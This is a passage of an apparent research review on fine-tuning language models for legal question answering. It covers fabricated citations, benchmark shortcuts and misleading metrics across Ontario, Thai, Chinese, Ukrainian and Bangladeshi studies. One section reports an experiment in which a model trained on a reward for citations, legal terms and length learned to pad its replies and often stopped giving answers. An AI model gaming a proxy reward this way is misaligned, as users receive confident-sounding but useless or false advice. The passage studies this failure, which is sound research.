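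The score is therefore the more informative result for the two retrieval versions. SFT and retrieval together earned 13 of 27 points, so at least 14 answers cited a real provision that was not a full match. Two things have to go right for a correct citation:

$$P(\text{correct}) = P(\text{provision is on the list}) \times P(\text{model picks it} \mid \text{it is on the list})$$

Most of the errors occurred because the right provision never reached the model. A longer list of retrieved provisions would include it more often, but would also give the model more wrong ones to choose from.

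Suppose, with invented numbers, that a short list contains the right provision 60% of the time and that, when it does, the untuned model picks it 75% of the time. The model then answers 45% of questions correctly. A longer list contains the right provision 80% of the time, but the untuned model picks it only 50% of the time when it is there, so accuracy falls to 40%. If SFT raises that 50% to 60%, accuracy with the longer list rises to 48%, the highest of the three.

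According to Asaria and colleagues, the combined system led because longer lists hurt the tuned model less than the untuned one. If so, SFT was useful for choosing among provisions in the prompt, even though it was a poor way to make the model remember them. The explanation is plausible, but the combined system led by 13 points to 12, a difference of one question.

They also tried a larger embedding model with a reranker, a second model that reads the question alongside each candidate and re-sorts the list. Neither this nor a larger, improved training set raised the score. They conclude that good performance on this task doesn't require specialised retrieval models or more data. But 27 questions are too few to support that conclusion, since a real improvement of five points would amount to little more than one extra correct answer. They still plan to try a stronger retriever tuned for short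 statutory text.

Other studies also found that models still make many errors with retrieval. *AI for Statutory Simplification* (2025) tested models on American state labour law. Retrieval helped them find relevant statutes they would otherwise have missed, but did little to reduce false positives. Manrique and colleagues cite earlier research in which commercial legal tools with retrieval answered 17% to 33% of questions incorrectly.

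### A lower score on synthetic questions

In the Ontario tests, the combined system scored 0.481 on questions from real users and 0.327 on the synthetic test set. Developers usually expect the opposite, because the synthetic questions are made in the same way as the training data.

One possible reason is that a language model asked to write questions from a statute can produce them for provisions that tenants rarely ask about, such as the quorum of the Landlord and Tenant Board or entrance fees in mobile home parks. Real questions are more likely to concern rent, repairs and eviction, where the wording of the question may lead more directly to the right provision. The near-duplicate filter probably also removed some of the easiest synthetic questions.

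The gap between the two results could also be due to chance, since it is smaller than the margin of error for a score of 13 out of 27, which is about 19 points either way. The comparison shows that a developer can't assume an in-distribution test will give the higher score, but it doesn't show that synthetic questions are generally harder. If the real questions do concentrate on a few popular topics, the 0.481 score is also weak evidence of how the system would handle the rest of the act.

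### How much weight the results can bear

Each of the 27 questions is worth 0.037 points. Asaria and colleagues ran each version only once, and a different random order of training examples could easily have changed a few answers. They also used the same questions to choose the best configuration. They say the combined system's lead over retrieval alone is within noise, and the system missed their target of 0.70 by about six questions.

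The larger differences are more convincing because a few changed answers would not reverse them. SFT reduced fabricated citations from about 22 to four, and retrieval alone earned eight more points than SFT alone. We can therefore be fairly confident that, for this model and training set, fine-tuning was much better at teaching the model to produce real citations than to choose the right ones. A larger model, or one trained for longer on the text of the act, might not have the same trouble.

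Errors in the answer key could affect any of the scores. One example in the paper pairs a question about notice of entry with section 26(1), but the usual notice rule is in section 27(1). If the 27 reference citations include similar mistakes, some correct answers would be scored as wrong and some wrong answers as correct.

It's also unclear how closely people supervised the work. Asaria and Salomone founded Transformer Lab, a Toronto company that sells an automated research system called Primus. Hemmadi (2026), in *Transformer Lab has built an AI tool to automate scientific research*, reported that the company had generated 30 papers with Primus in two months, including work on making AI cite legal provisions accurately. This description fits the Ontario study, but the article doesn't name it and the paper doesn't mention Primus. According to BetaKit's *Transformer Lab wants to automate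 research with new AI tool Primus*, the company claims the system can go from a question to a finished paper in hours or days without further human direction. Automated work can be sound, but the possible lack of supervision makes it more important to check the answer key against the act.

Asaria and colleagues judged the four versions by their citations, not by validation loss, so the comparison doesn't show whether a developer watching the loss would have expected the SFT model to cite well. They also reported no measure of general ability, and the SFT model's citation score of 0.148 doesn't show whether it became worse at other tasks, such as adding up rent arrears.

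## Legal models compared with general models on invented citations

In the Ontario experiment, fine-tuning made fabricated citations much rarer. Other comparisons between legal models and their base models mostly show a drop in fabrication too. The exception is a Thai legal model that stopped using its search tool and invented nearly three times as large a share of its citations as its base model did.

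### Counting invented sections of Thai law

*NitiBench+* takes its questions from the decisions of three Thai courts. In the November 2026 results, 33 models answered 500 sets of questions under three conditions: from memory, with a tool that searches Thai statutes, and with a prompt that included the sections the court relied on. A panel of three language models marked each answer out of ten under the Thai Bar Council's grading rules.

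The researchers counted a citation as hallucinated if its law or section was missing from a collection of 106,041 sections of 5,912 laws, including repealed ones. They left out references with no section number and citations they couldn't check against the collection, such as those to ministerial regulations or to repealed laws whose text it lacks. These exclusions avoid penalizing a model for gaps in the collection, but a made-up section of a regulation could go uncounted.

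The hallucination rate is the number of hallucinated citations divided by the number checked, so it doesn't show how many false citations users see. Suppose a base model makes 100 citations and invents 15% of them, while its tuned version makes 200 and invents 11%. The tuned model has the lower rate but produces more false citations, 22 compared with 15.

### Small and frontier models without a search tool

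The strongest models almost never invented a section when working from memory alone. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 sections, and all of them exist. Google's Gemini 4 Argon invented one of the 3,692 it cited. At the other extreme, Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, an open model from NVIDIA with about 30 billion parameters, invented 53.0% of the sections it cited.

Size doesn't fully explain the difference. OpenThaiGPT has only eight billion parameters, but its rate was 23.8%, less than half of Nemotron's. Knowledge of Thai law probably matters more. The researchers compared each model's citations with the court's using F1, which combines the share of cited sections that were right with the share of right sections that the model cited, and equals 1 for a perfect match. Answering from memory, the models from the large commercial providers scored 0.26 to 0.60, while most of the open models scored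 0.16 or less.

Even the best of those scores is far from 1, so a model can cite only real sections and still differ from the court on which ones matter. When models had the search tool and cited many more sections than the court did, 78% of the extra sections came from an act the court had also cited, so some of them may be useful to a reader.

Legal tuning affected the rate of invented citations much less than the choice of model did. GLM 5.3 Flash, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, invented 14.9% of the citations it gave from memory, and its legal version, GLM 5.3 FlashX Legal, invented 11.1%. Each model answered every question only once, so chance could account for part of this gap.

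### Which Thai models have a true base for comparison

A fair test of fine-tuning compares a model with the exact model it came from. *NitiBench+* has five such pairs, but only two of the tuned models are specifically legal: GLM 5.3 FlashX Legal and OpenThai 2.0 Legal. The other three are general adaptations to Thai or to the region's languages. These are the results for all five pairs when the search tool was available:

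| Base model | Tuned model | Invented by base | Invented by tuned model | Searches per item, base | Searches per item, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 Flash | GLM 5.3 FlashX Legal | 1.1% | 0.0% | 10.3 | 16.1 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | OpenThai 2.0 Legal | 6.7% | 19.4% | 2.9 | 0.0 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | SEA-LION v4.8 30B | 0.5% | 0.1% | 2.9 | 4.7 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | SEA-LION v4.8 120B | 0.0% | 1.0% | 6.5 | 6.2 |
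| Qwen3.8 27B | OpenThai 2.0 27B | 0.1% | 0.0% | 17.6 | 16.6 |

OpenThai 2.0 Legal is the only model in the table with a large increase, and the only one that never searched. Its 19.4% is therefore closer to a rate from memory, where its base model invented 53.0%. On that comparison, legal tuning made the model less likely to invent a section. The comparison is rough, because having the tool available seems to have changed the model's answers even though it never used it. On the full set of questions, its match with the court's sections was 0.073 without the tool and 0.005 with it.

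Nobody has tested why the model stopped searching. Its training examples may have contained finished answers and no searches, which would have taught it not to search, just as training on answers without reasoning taught other models to skip their reasoning. But the lack of searches can't be the whole problem, because the model also became worse at applying the law it was given. When the prompt already contained the court's sections, OpenThai 2.0 Legal scored 1.92 out of ten, against 2.78 for its base model.

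GLM 5.3 FlashX Legal, by contrast, searched more than its base, and its score with the tool rose from 4.80 to 5.43. Its score from memory fell slightly, from 3.08 to 2.91. The researchers conclude that legal training taught the model to search for law and apply it, but did not teach it the law itself. All the models ran with the same prompt and their default settings, so a prompt written for one of them might change its result.

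Qwen3-8B, which invented 19.2% of its citations with the tool available, and four Thai models of the same size were all built from Alibaba's Qwen3-8B-Base. Alibaba tuned that base to make Qwen3-8B. A Thai project instead trained it on more Thai text to make ThaiLLM-8B, which other groups then tuned to make the four Thai models. ThaiLLM-8B can't hold a conversation, so the researchers couldn't test it. Any difference between Qwen3-8B and a Thai model therefore reflects both the extra Thai text and the different tuning.

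Comparing the four Thai models with each other is more useful, because they were all tuned from the same parent model. With the search tool available, their rates of invented citations ranged from 2.0% to 23.8%. Pathumma had the lowest rate and searched the most. THaLLE and OpenThaiGPT never searched, but their different tuning still led to rates of 11.3% and 23.8%, respectively.

### Spotting a wrong citation and producing a right one

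*LegalCiteBench* tests models on American case law without retrieval. It has 23,646 questions based on 1,000 court opinions, divided into five tasks:

- Given a legal problem, list the cases that the court cited.
- Given some of those cases, list the rest.
- Find and correct an error in a citation, such as a wrong page or volume number.
- Name the case behind an anonymised description.
- Decide whether a named case supports a principle, and give the right case if it doesn't.

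Every model did very poorly on the first two tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, had the best scores, 6.80 and 6.35 out of 100. SaulLM-54B, a model trained for law, scored 3.77 and 4.06, slightly below Llama-3.1-70B, a general model that scored 3.82 and 4.34.

The scores are low partly because the tasks are harsh. A court may cite dozens of cases, while most models were limited to 400 tokens per answer. A real and relevant case also counts as wrong if the court didn't cite it. The low scores therefore show that the models couldn't reproduce a court's list, but they don't show how many of the cases the models named were invented.

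The same problem affects the benchmark's measure of misleading answers. This is the share of low-scoring answers, on the three tasks that ask for cases, that named a case instead of admitting uncertainty. It was 97.7% for SaulLM and above 94% for 20 of the 21 models. Some of those answers may have named real cases that would have helped a lawyer. Still, the measure shows that legal training had not taught SaulLM to admit when it didn't know.

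SaulLM did much better at finding errors in citations, scoring 75.6 out of 100, while the next best model scored 58.7. But the scoring gives partial credit for wrong answers. A model that called every citation wrong and never offered a correction would get 40, and 16 of the 21 models scored between 41 and 48. A model that called every citation correct would get 60 if half of them were correct. SaulLM beat both strategies, so it had some skill, but less than 75.6 suggests.

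Scores for judging whether a named case supports a principle were higher still, up to 96 for the small Mistral-7B, but a model can answer some of these questions by noticing that two case names differ. To make a wrong example, the researchers changed only the case named at the end. One question explains what the Utah Supreme Court held in the *Womack* estate case, then asks whether a lawyer can cite a Kansas hospital case for that principle.

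SaulLM's results fit the pattern in American housing law, where tuned models ranked citations far better than they wrote them. *LegalCiteBench* doesn't compare SaulLM with its base model, so these results don't show what legal training changed.

### Training aimed at accurate statutes

Hu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Improving Factuality in Legal Question Answering*, tried to reduce false citations of Chinese law. They tuned two open models on about 16,000 questions and answers. GPT-4-turbo wrote the answers, and in most of them the researchers replaced any doubtful statute with the closest match in a database of real ones. For the rest, GPT-4-turbo wrote a question from a specific provision and answered it with the provision's text in the prompt. Three lawyers checked 100 of the examples and rejected fewer than 4%.

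Training had two stages. The first was ordinary SFT. In the second, the model answered the training questions itself, and the researchers trained it to prefer the reference answer to its own. They repeated this for three rounds, each time dropping the questions that the model now answered well and without a false statute. The loss for each remaining question was

$$L = -h\,\frac{\log p_\theta(y_w \mid q)}{|y_w|} - \log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{p_\theta(y_w \mid q)}{p_{\text{prev}}(y_w \mid q)} - \beta \log\frac{p_\theta(y_l \mid q)}{p_{\text{prev}}(y_l \mid q)}\right)$$

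Here $y_w$ is the reference answer, $|y_w|$ is its length in tokens, $y_l$ is the model's own answer, and $p_{\text{prev}}$ is the probability under the previous round's model. The switch $h$ turns on the first term, the SFT loss, when the model's own answer contains a false statute. The second term falls when the model raises the probability of the reference answer relative to that of its own answer. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the second term responds to changes in the probabilities.

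SFT trains a model only on correct answers. The second stage also lowers the probability of false statutes the model itself generates, so it trains against errors that validation with teacher forcing doesn't test.

Hu and colleagues then tested the models on 1,988 questions covering more than 800 provisions. They counted a cited statute as accurate only if its name, number and quoted text were all correct. They also had a language model rate the statutes' relevance from 0 to 10.

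| Model | Stage | Accurate statutes | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | Before tuning | 7.5% | 5.6 |
| Qwen2 7B | After SFT | 24.2% | 5.2 |
| Qwen2 7B | After both stages | 27.4% | 5.9 |
| GLM4 9B | Before tuning | 6.5% | 5.1 |
| GLM4 9B | After SFT | 26.9% | 5.8 |
| GLM4 9B | After both stages | 38.4% | 7.0 |

GPT-4o, a much larger general model from 2024, got 16.0% of its statutes fully right. Without question filtering, GLM4 reached only 28.5% after the second stage, little better than after SFT. The Qwen model gained less, and another published preference-training method did slightly better on it, at 28.5%.

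Supervised fine-tuning more than tripled the share of statutes that the Qwen model quoted accurately, but the statutes became less relevant. This resembles the Ontario result, in which the tuned model cited real provisions that usually didn't answer the question. Even the best model got the name, number or text wrong in more than 60% of the statutes it quoted.

Some of the improvement may come from the models learning to quote statutes word for word. The measure excludes citations that give only a name and number, and it counts a paraphrase as false. The training answers quoted statutes verbatim, so SFT taught the models the style the test required. GPT-4o mini got less than 1% of its statutes fully right, yet its legal claims scored 8.9 out of 10 for truthfulness, higher than either model after SFT.

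Hu and colleagues also tested the tuned GLM4 model on two sets of legal questions from outside their own benchmark. It improved on both, and its accuracy on case analysis rose from 54.4% to 63.0%. Neither set would show whether the model had lost general abilities such as arithmetic, and the researchers acknowledge that further rounds of training could make it worse in some areas.

### Why published rates are hard to compare

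The same citations can look mostly sound or mostly wrong, depending on the measure. Suppose a model gives ten citations and quotes the text of each. Two refer to sections that don't exist. Three refer to the right section but misquote it. Four accurately quote a real section that doesn't apply. One is right in every respect.

| Test | Citations that pass |
|---|---|
| The section exists | 80% |
| Name, number and quoted text are all accurate | 50% |
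| The section governs the point | 40% |
| All of these | 10% |

*NitiBench+* would report that the model invented 20% of its citations, while Hu and colleagues would report that half of its statutes were hallucinated. A tenant could rely on only one of the ten citations. The 38.4% for GLM4 therefore can't be compared with the 11.1% for the Thai legal model, even after subtracting one of them from 100. The useful comparison is between a model and its base on the same test.

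### The base model and what the tuning rewards

These comparisons don't support the claim that legal fine-tuning generally causes fabrication. The tuned model did better than its base in the Ontario comparison, one Thai pair and both Chinese pairs. OpenThai 2.0 Legal fabricated more than its base only when the base had a search tool and used it.

All of these base models had little knowledge of the law in question, so tuning had many false citations to remove and few correct ones to damage. Claude Fable 5.1, by contrast, invents no sections of Thai law, so tuning could not lower its rate of invented citations, but could raise it by disturbing the model's existing knowledge. The experiments on unknown facts suggest this could happen, but none of these studies tuned a model that already had such good knowledge of the law.

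The results also depend on what the training rewards. Hu and colleagues checked statutes in both the training answers and the model's own answers, and the Ontario researchers trained directly on pairs of questions and citations. Both groups were trying to improve citations, so their results show what careful tuning can achieve. A developer who trains on a law firm's old letters, without checking the statutes or allowing the model to say it doesn't know, may get a worse result. The developer of the housing-law model would need to count invented citations before and after tuning under the conditions its users will have, including the search tool if the product has one.

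## Legal test scores earned without using the law

Comparing a model's scores before and after tuning helps a developer only if the model has to use the law to score well. In several legal experiments from 2026, scores could rise without it because the wrong answers were easy to recognise, tuning had taught the model the expected answer format, or the training reward favoured long answers. A validation set can't reveal such a shortcut if the shortcut also works on that set.

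### A 99.7% score from one template

Ovcharov (2026), in *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle*, trained a small Qwen model to prefer correct citations of Ukrainian law to false ones. He made a pair of texts from each of 2,244 court decisions from 2024. Both followed the same fixed template and differed in a single citation, correct in one and false in the other. He used 1,795 pairs for training and 224 for validation.

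This training, like Hu and colleagues' second stage, used a preference loss, which compares the correct text with the false text. Over three runs, the model preferred the correct text in 99.7% of validation pairs, with an average validation loss of 0.0049. A model with no preference would have a loss of $\ln 2$, or about 0.69.

The two texts are identical up to the citation, so that part cancels out of the preference loss, which depends only on the citation and the words after it. This avoids the weakness of the constructed legal answer, where the prose hid the citation's effect on the loss. A developer could easily take 99.7% as proof that the model knows which article applies.

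Ovcharov warns against this reading, because most of the false citations were easy to recognise. In about a quarter of the pairs, his software had replaced the article number with one between 9000 and 9999, higher than any article number in a Ukrainian code. He says a model could spot the false citation in these pairs by the length of the number alone. In about half of the pairs, the false citation named an unrelated code, which clashed with the surrounding text. Accuracy passed 95% within 30 of the 339 weight updates, which is consistent with an easy task.

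These two shortcuts can't explain the whole score. In the remaining quarter, the false citation named a different article of the right code. If the model had guessed on those, it would have scored only about 87.5% overall. Nobody has tested whether it did better because it had learned some law or because it had learned which articles courts cite most often. Knowing the most cited articles could have helped because a randomly chosen replacement would usually be a less common one.

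Ovcharov has withdrawn an earlier claim that this kind of training could substitute for human oversight. He suggests a harder test in which false citations refer to neighbouring articles or to provisions no longer in force, and in which the model writes its own citations.

### How a validation split inherits a shortcut

Suppose a developer uses the template "Under section __ of the Tenancy Act, the landlord must give notice" to make 1,000 pairs, each with one correct and one false citation. The correct section numbers have one to three digits, and the false ones are random four-digit numbers. The developer trains on 900 pairs and validates on 100, then writes another test in which each false citation uses the number of a neighbouring section, with the same number of digits as the correct one.

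| What the model learned | Training pairs | Validation pairs | Neighbouring sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| To prefer the shorter number | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Which section governs notice | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The validation score is the same for both models. The developer has to change how the false citations are made. Early stopping wouldn't help, because the shortcut works equally well on the training and validation sets. Holding out whole statutes wouldn't help either, because the false citations to those statutes would still have four digits.

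A developer who suspects a particular shortcut can vary it on purpose in the test data. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) does this with 582 biographies to test occupation prediction. In the "matched" version, one occupation has 276 men and 15 women and the other has the reverse, in line with the training data. The "reversed" version swaps these proportions, and the "balanced" version makes gender independent of occupation. A classifier that used only gender would be right about 95% of the time on the matched version, 5% on the reversed one and 50% on the balanced one. For the tenancy pairs, a reversed test would give the correct citation the longer number.

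Some shortcuts are too diffuse to isolate like this. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) examined a popular collection of real and fake news in which all the real articles came from one news agency. The agency's name appeared in 99.2% of them and almost none of the fake ones. Removing the name, the topic labels and thousands of duplicate articles lowered a simple classifier's F1 score only from 0.9935 to 0.9814, because the writing style still revealed the source.

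Verma then trained a small language model, DistilBERT, on some topics and tested it on others. Its F1 was 0.9995 on validation articles from the training topics but 0.689 on the new topics, even after Verma adjusted for the different share of fake articles. On a separate collection of political claims, it ranked true and false statements barely better than chance. A developer building a legal model from examples that all come from one firm or one question-writing model could have the same problem, although classifying news is a different task from giving legal advice.

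### How the reference database changes the fabrication rate

Ovcharov's main finding is about the database he used to check whether citations exist. He put 100 questions on Ukrainian law to four commercial models and checked every article they cited against a database of citations from court decisions. He then checked the same answers against a version of the database rebuilt about ten weeks later.

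| | Earlier database | Later database |
|---|---|---|
| Citation records from court decisions | about 467,000 | 331 million |
| Distinct provisions | 21,736 | 316,899 |
| Apparent fabrication rate, by model | 15–21% | 0.1–1.1% |

The models' answers hadn't changed. A provision enters this kind of database only if a court decision in the collection cites it, so a small collection misses real provisions that courts rarely cite. If the database contains a random share $p$ of all citation records, a provision with $k$ records is present with probability

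$$1-(1-p)^k$$

When $p$ is 0.15%, roughly the earlier database's share, a provision that courts cited 1,000 times has a 78% chance of being present, and one they cited 100 times has a 14% chance. Ovcharov used this formula to predict the models' scores on the earlier database and was off by less than two percentage points on average, even though the formula contains no information about the models.

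Ovcharov also compared the rejected citations with a separate register of legislation. For a fifth system, which used retrieval, the earlier database had rejected 54 different citations, all to real articles. The later database rejected four of the 1,108 different citations in the full set of answers. Two were clear inventions, and one of them cited Article 393 of a Housing Code that ends at Article 193. The third was to a real article that no court in the collection had cited. The fourth may have been to a repealed article, but he couldn't confirm this.

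The lower rates are much more accurate, but they may be slightly too low. The larger database contains some garbled entries that could match an invented citation, and the software that extracted citations from the answers recognised only the main codes and the constitution, so it would miss a made-up statute. With only 100 questions, the differences between the four models were also too small to rank them reliably on either database.

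Checking citations against an incomplete database can make fine-tuning look better than it is. Suppose the database contains 95% of commonly cited provisions and 20% of the rest, and neither the base model nor the tuned one ever invents a citation. If the base model cites common and uncommon provisions equally often, the check rejects 42.5% of its citations. If tuning raises the share of common provisions to 90%, the check rejects only 12.5%. The developer would report a large drop in fabrication even though neither model fabricated anything. Checking against the full text of the statutes, including repealed ones, largely avoids this problem.

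### What the answer format added to the score

*Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?* (Mahadi, Alam and colleagues, 2026) tested six small models on Bangladeshi law before and after LoRA tuning. The training set had 1,728 examples in Bangla and English, each with the section of law needed to answer it. About a third were multiple-choice questions, which the model had to answer in one line with a fixed format, giving only the letter.

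The researchers then gave the models 199 questions from the Bangladesh Bar Council exams, in both languages, and read the answers in three ways. These are the results for Qwen3.5-2B in one training run:

| How the researchers read the answer | Base model | Tuned model | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a line in the exact format counts | 4.0% | 54.0% | 50.0 |
| Any answer letter in the text counts | 33.2% | 54.0% | 20.9 |
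| The most probable of A, B, C and D counts | 51.0% | 54.0% | 3.0 |

The base model used the required format in only 5.8% of its replies, so the first method marked most of its correct choices as wrong. Nearly all of the 50-point gain came from learning to write the answer line, which may be useful to a developer who needs a fixed format but isn't legal knowledge. For another model, Gemma-4-E2B, changing the scoring method turned a gain of 10.1 points into a loss of 2.5.

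An earlier version of the study from July 2026 includes a more extreme scoring error. A tuned 2B model gave a wrong answer and cited a subsection that doesn't exist, and the scoring software recorded a letter from the invented citation as the model's answer. Mahadi and colleagues picked this case by hand, so it doesn't show how often such errors happen.

### Replacing the section that answers the question

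Mahadi and colleagues couldn't tell whether retrieval had found the right section for the exam questions, so they wrote 150 new questions and tested each model under three conditions. In the first, the prompt contained no law. In the second, it contained five sections of one act, including the governing section, which answers the question. In the third, they replaced the governing section with another from the same act. If a model does equally well after the swap, it isn't using the governing section.

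Two legally trained reviewers confirmed all 150 answers. The researchers asked each question with its four options in four different orders and counted it as correct only if the model got it right every time. This was to prevent lucky guesses and a preference for one letter from inflating the scores. Random guessing would score 0.4%. The tuned scores below are averages over three training runs.

| Model | No law: base | No law: tuned | Governing section: base | Governing section: tuned | Swapped: base | Swapped: tuned |
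|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 28.7% | 44.9% | 27.3% | 41.8% | 24.0% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 38.7% | 52.0% | 57.3% | 71.8% | 49.3% | 57.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 50.7% | 53.8% | 68.0% | 70.2% | 58.0% | 55.3% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 57.3% | 60.0% | 76.7% | 78.4% | 64.0% | 63.6% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 70.0% | 58.9% | 84.7% | 78.7% | 69.3% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 76.7% | 69.1% | 94.0% | 91.1% | 79.3% | 77.1% |

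Five of the six base models did use the law. Their scores rose by 15 to 19 points when the prompt included the governing section and fell by 8 to 15 points when the researchers replaced that section. After tuning, the same replacement lowered these five models' scores by about 14 to 15 points.

To find out whether tuning had made the models rely more on the law, the researchers compared how much the law helped before and after:

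$$(\text{tuned, with law} - \text{tuned, no law}) - (\text{base, with law} - \text{base, no law})$$

Qwen3.5-0.8B's score with the law rose from 57.3% to 71.8%, but its score without the law rose by nearly as much, so the law added only about one point more than before. Across the six models, the change in the number of points the law added ranged from −1.8 to +5.1, and none of the changes was clearly different from zero. The two largest increases, for Gemma and Qwen3.5-4B, occurred because both models had become much worse at answering without the law.

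Llama-3.2-1B is the clearest case of a score rising without help from the supplied law. After tuning, its score with the law rose by 14.4 points, but it still scored slightly higher without it. It may have learned some of the law in training, which covered the same acts. It may also have become less biased towards particular answer letters, since its accuracy on the Bangla exam varied much less with the position of the correct option after tuning.

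The evidence that tuning doesn't increase reliance on the law is limited. With 150 questions, the margins of error are about eight points, so the study could have missed a modest increase. The swap lowered Qwen3.5-0.8B's score by eight points before tuning and 14 afterwards, which suggests more reliance on the governing section, although the researchers didn't test whether that difference was larger than chance. On the bar exam, retrieved law helped three of the smaller models more after tuning than before, but some of that extra benefit disappeared when the comparison used irrelevant legal text instead of no law. Training also included only one section per question, while the tests included five. Training with five might teach a model to pick out the right one.

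The experiment is another case in which validation loss did not reveal a drop in performance. The researchers kept all questions about a section in the same split, chose the learning rate by validation loss and used early stopping. Qwen3.5-4B finished with a validation loss of 0.647, slightly below its training loss of 0.691, so the losses showed no sign of overfitting. Its score without the law supplied still fell by 7.6 points after fine-tuning. Gemma's losses did suggest overfitting, since its validation loss was 0.875 and its training loss only 0.132.

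### A reward for sounding like a lawyer

Reinforcement learning can push a model towards a shortcut much harder than SFT does. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, deliberately trained Qwen3-8B on a reward that ignored whether its answers were right:

$$r = 1.0\,c + 0.7\,l + 0.3\,w$$

Here $c$, $l$ and $w$ are the numbers of citations, legal terms and words in an answer. Each is measured in standard deviations from the untuned model's average and limited to three in either direction. In training by group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model wrote eight answers to each question, and those with above-average rewards were made more likely.

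SFT would have trained the model to copy example answers instead. If those answers averaged two citations, the model's loss would tend to rise if it wrote five. Sahoo and Shenk's reward scores an answer with five citations above one with two, even if all five are false. SFT also trains the model to write the final "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No" if the examples include it, whereas this reward gave no credit for answering.

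During training, the average reward rose from about −0.5 to +1.7. The researchers tested the model on 320 yes-or-no questions, 20 from each of 16 legal tasks:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, counting a missing answer as wrong | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Replies with a readable answer | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Accuracy when it gave an answer | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Citations per reply | 0.06 | 0.61 |
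| Legal terms per reply | 0.09 | 1.08 |
| Words per reply | 107 | 193 |

The fall in accuracy came from missing answers. Sahoo and Shenk describe this as strategic abstention, but acknowledge that the model may have run out of space. Replies were limited to 256 tokens, and the prompt asked for the answer at the end. By the second half of training, replies averaged 250 tokens, so many probably stopped before reaching the answer. This explanation is plausible because the reward gave the model no reason to omit a short final answer, except to save space. Testing the same model with a higher limit would help settle the question, but the researchers haven't done so.

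The test pool was also too small to show whether the model's legal ability had survived. After training, the model gave only about 35 readable answers, so its 65.7% score could reflect a true accuracy from 49% to 79%. On a separate set of 84 questions, it answered five and got one right. All the results come from one model and one training run.

The model cited more cases after training. Software found 12 case names in its 84 replies, including "Boxx v. Long" five times. All 12 passed a format check, but nobody looked them up, so the study doesn't give a fabrication rate.

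Sahoo and Shenk recommend rewarding correct answers, penalising missing answers and asking for the answer first. They also suggest counting only citations that appear in a case-law database. This would remove the reward for invented cases, but if the database is incomplete, it would also teach the model to avoid real cases that are missing from it.

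## A study-abroad adviser that matched its test data and got facts wrong

If the held-out reference answers are false, a model can score better by repeating them. Hosen (2025), in *A LoRA-Based Approach to Fine-Tuning LLMs for Educational Guidance in Resource-Constrained Settings*, found signs of this in a chatbot that advises students who want to study abroad. After fine-tuning, its answers were closer to the reference answers, but it made factual errors that the base model had not. One language model had written both the training answers and the reference answers, and many of its answers were wrong.

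### Training loss and the 50-question comparison

The fourth version of Hosen's paper differs greatly from the first. Hosen tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, an open model with about seven billion parameters, using QLoRA, a form of LoRA that saves memory by storing each frozen weight in four bits. The weights then take up about 3.5 gigabytes, compared with 14 at the usual 16 bits, so the training could run on free graphics processors with 16 gigabytes each. Gemini 1.0 Pro, an early Google model, wrote all 2,676 conversations between students and advisers. Hosen used 2,274 for training and held out the rest.

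Over three epochs, the training loss fell from 1.01 to 0.34. In terms of a typical token, the model's probability for the correct one rose from about 36% to 71%. Some of that could be memorisation, since the model saw every conversation three times. Hosen reports no validation loss and no test of general ability. For held-out text, he compared the two models' answers to 50 prompts:

| Measure | Base model | Tuned model |
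|---|---|---|
| Similarity to Gemini's answers (BERTScore F1) | | 0.063 higher |
| Share of prompts on which the judge preferred it | 46% | 18% |
| Factual errors confirmed against sources | 0 | 4 |

The judge was a language model from Anthropic's Sonnet family, and it wasn't told which model had written which answer. It picked the base model's answer on 23 prompts and the tuned model's on nine. If it were equally likely to pick either model's answer, a split at least that uneven would occur about 2% of the time.

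In one of the four errors, the tuned model tied international students' eligibility for Medicare, Australia's public health scheme, to a period of six months. According to *Overseas Student Health Cover*, an Australian government page, eligibility depends on the student's home country. Students from seven countries, including the United Kingdom, Italy and New Zealand, can apply under agreements with their governments, but they still need private cover. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *International students* fact sheet quotes the visa condition that requires students to keep adequate health insurance throughout their stay. A student who expected to move to Medicare after six months could let the insurance lapse, breach the visa condition and have to pay for treatment.

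A model can avoid errors by declining to answer, but the base model did answer this question. It said that international students are not eligible for Medicare, which is right for most students but wrong for those from the seven countries. Even the base model's count of zero is therefore slightly too low.

### How false references reward false answers

BERTScore uses a language model to turn each token into a vector that reflects its meaning in context. If an answer has token vectors $a_1,\dots,a_m$ and the reference has $r_1,\dots,r_n$, then

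$$P=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_{j}\cos(a_i,r_j),\qquad R=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\max_{i}\cos(a_i,r_j),\qquad F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

$P$ is high if everything in the answer resembles something in the reference, and $R$ is high if the answer covers everything in the reference. Suppose the reference says, "International students can join Medicare after 12 months." An answer that repeats this sentence but says "six months" matches it almost token for token. An answer that correctly explains the agreements with seven countries would probably get a lower score because it matches the reference much less closely.

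*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that BERTScore measures similarity of meaning, not correctness. Copying Gemini's headings, lists and tone would also raise the score, so most of the tuned model's gain may have nothing to do with facts. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that similarity scores often reward fluent but wrong answers to factual questions, and that BERTScore disagreed substantially with a strong model judge.

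Developers of advising chatbots still use such scores as evidence of accuracy. *Fine-Tuned Large Language Models for Enhanced Automated Academic Advising* (2025), which describes a chatbot for a university in the United Arab Emirates, cites a rise from 0.45 to 0.78 in BLEU, a measure of overlapping word sequences. Fifty students also rated the chatbot's accuracy at 4.6 out of five. The overlap is some evidence of accuracy if the reference answers state the university's policies correctly, but one wrong deadline would barely lower the score. The ratings are also weak evidence unless the students already knew the right answers.

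Validation loss has the same problem as BERTScore when the references are false. If $p_G$ is the probability with which the generator (here, Gemini) writes each answer, the expected loss of the tuned model is

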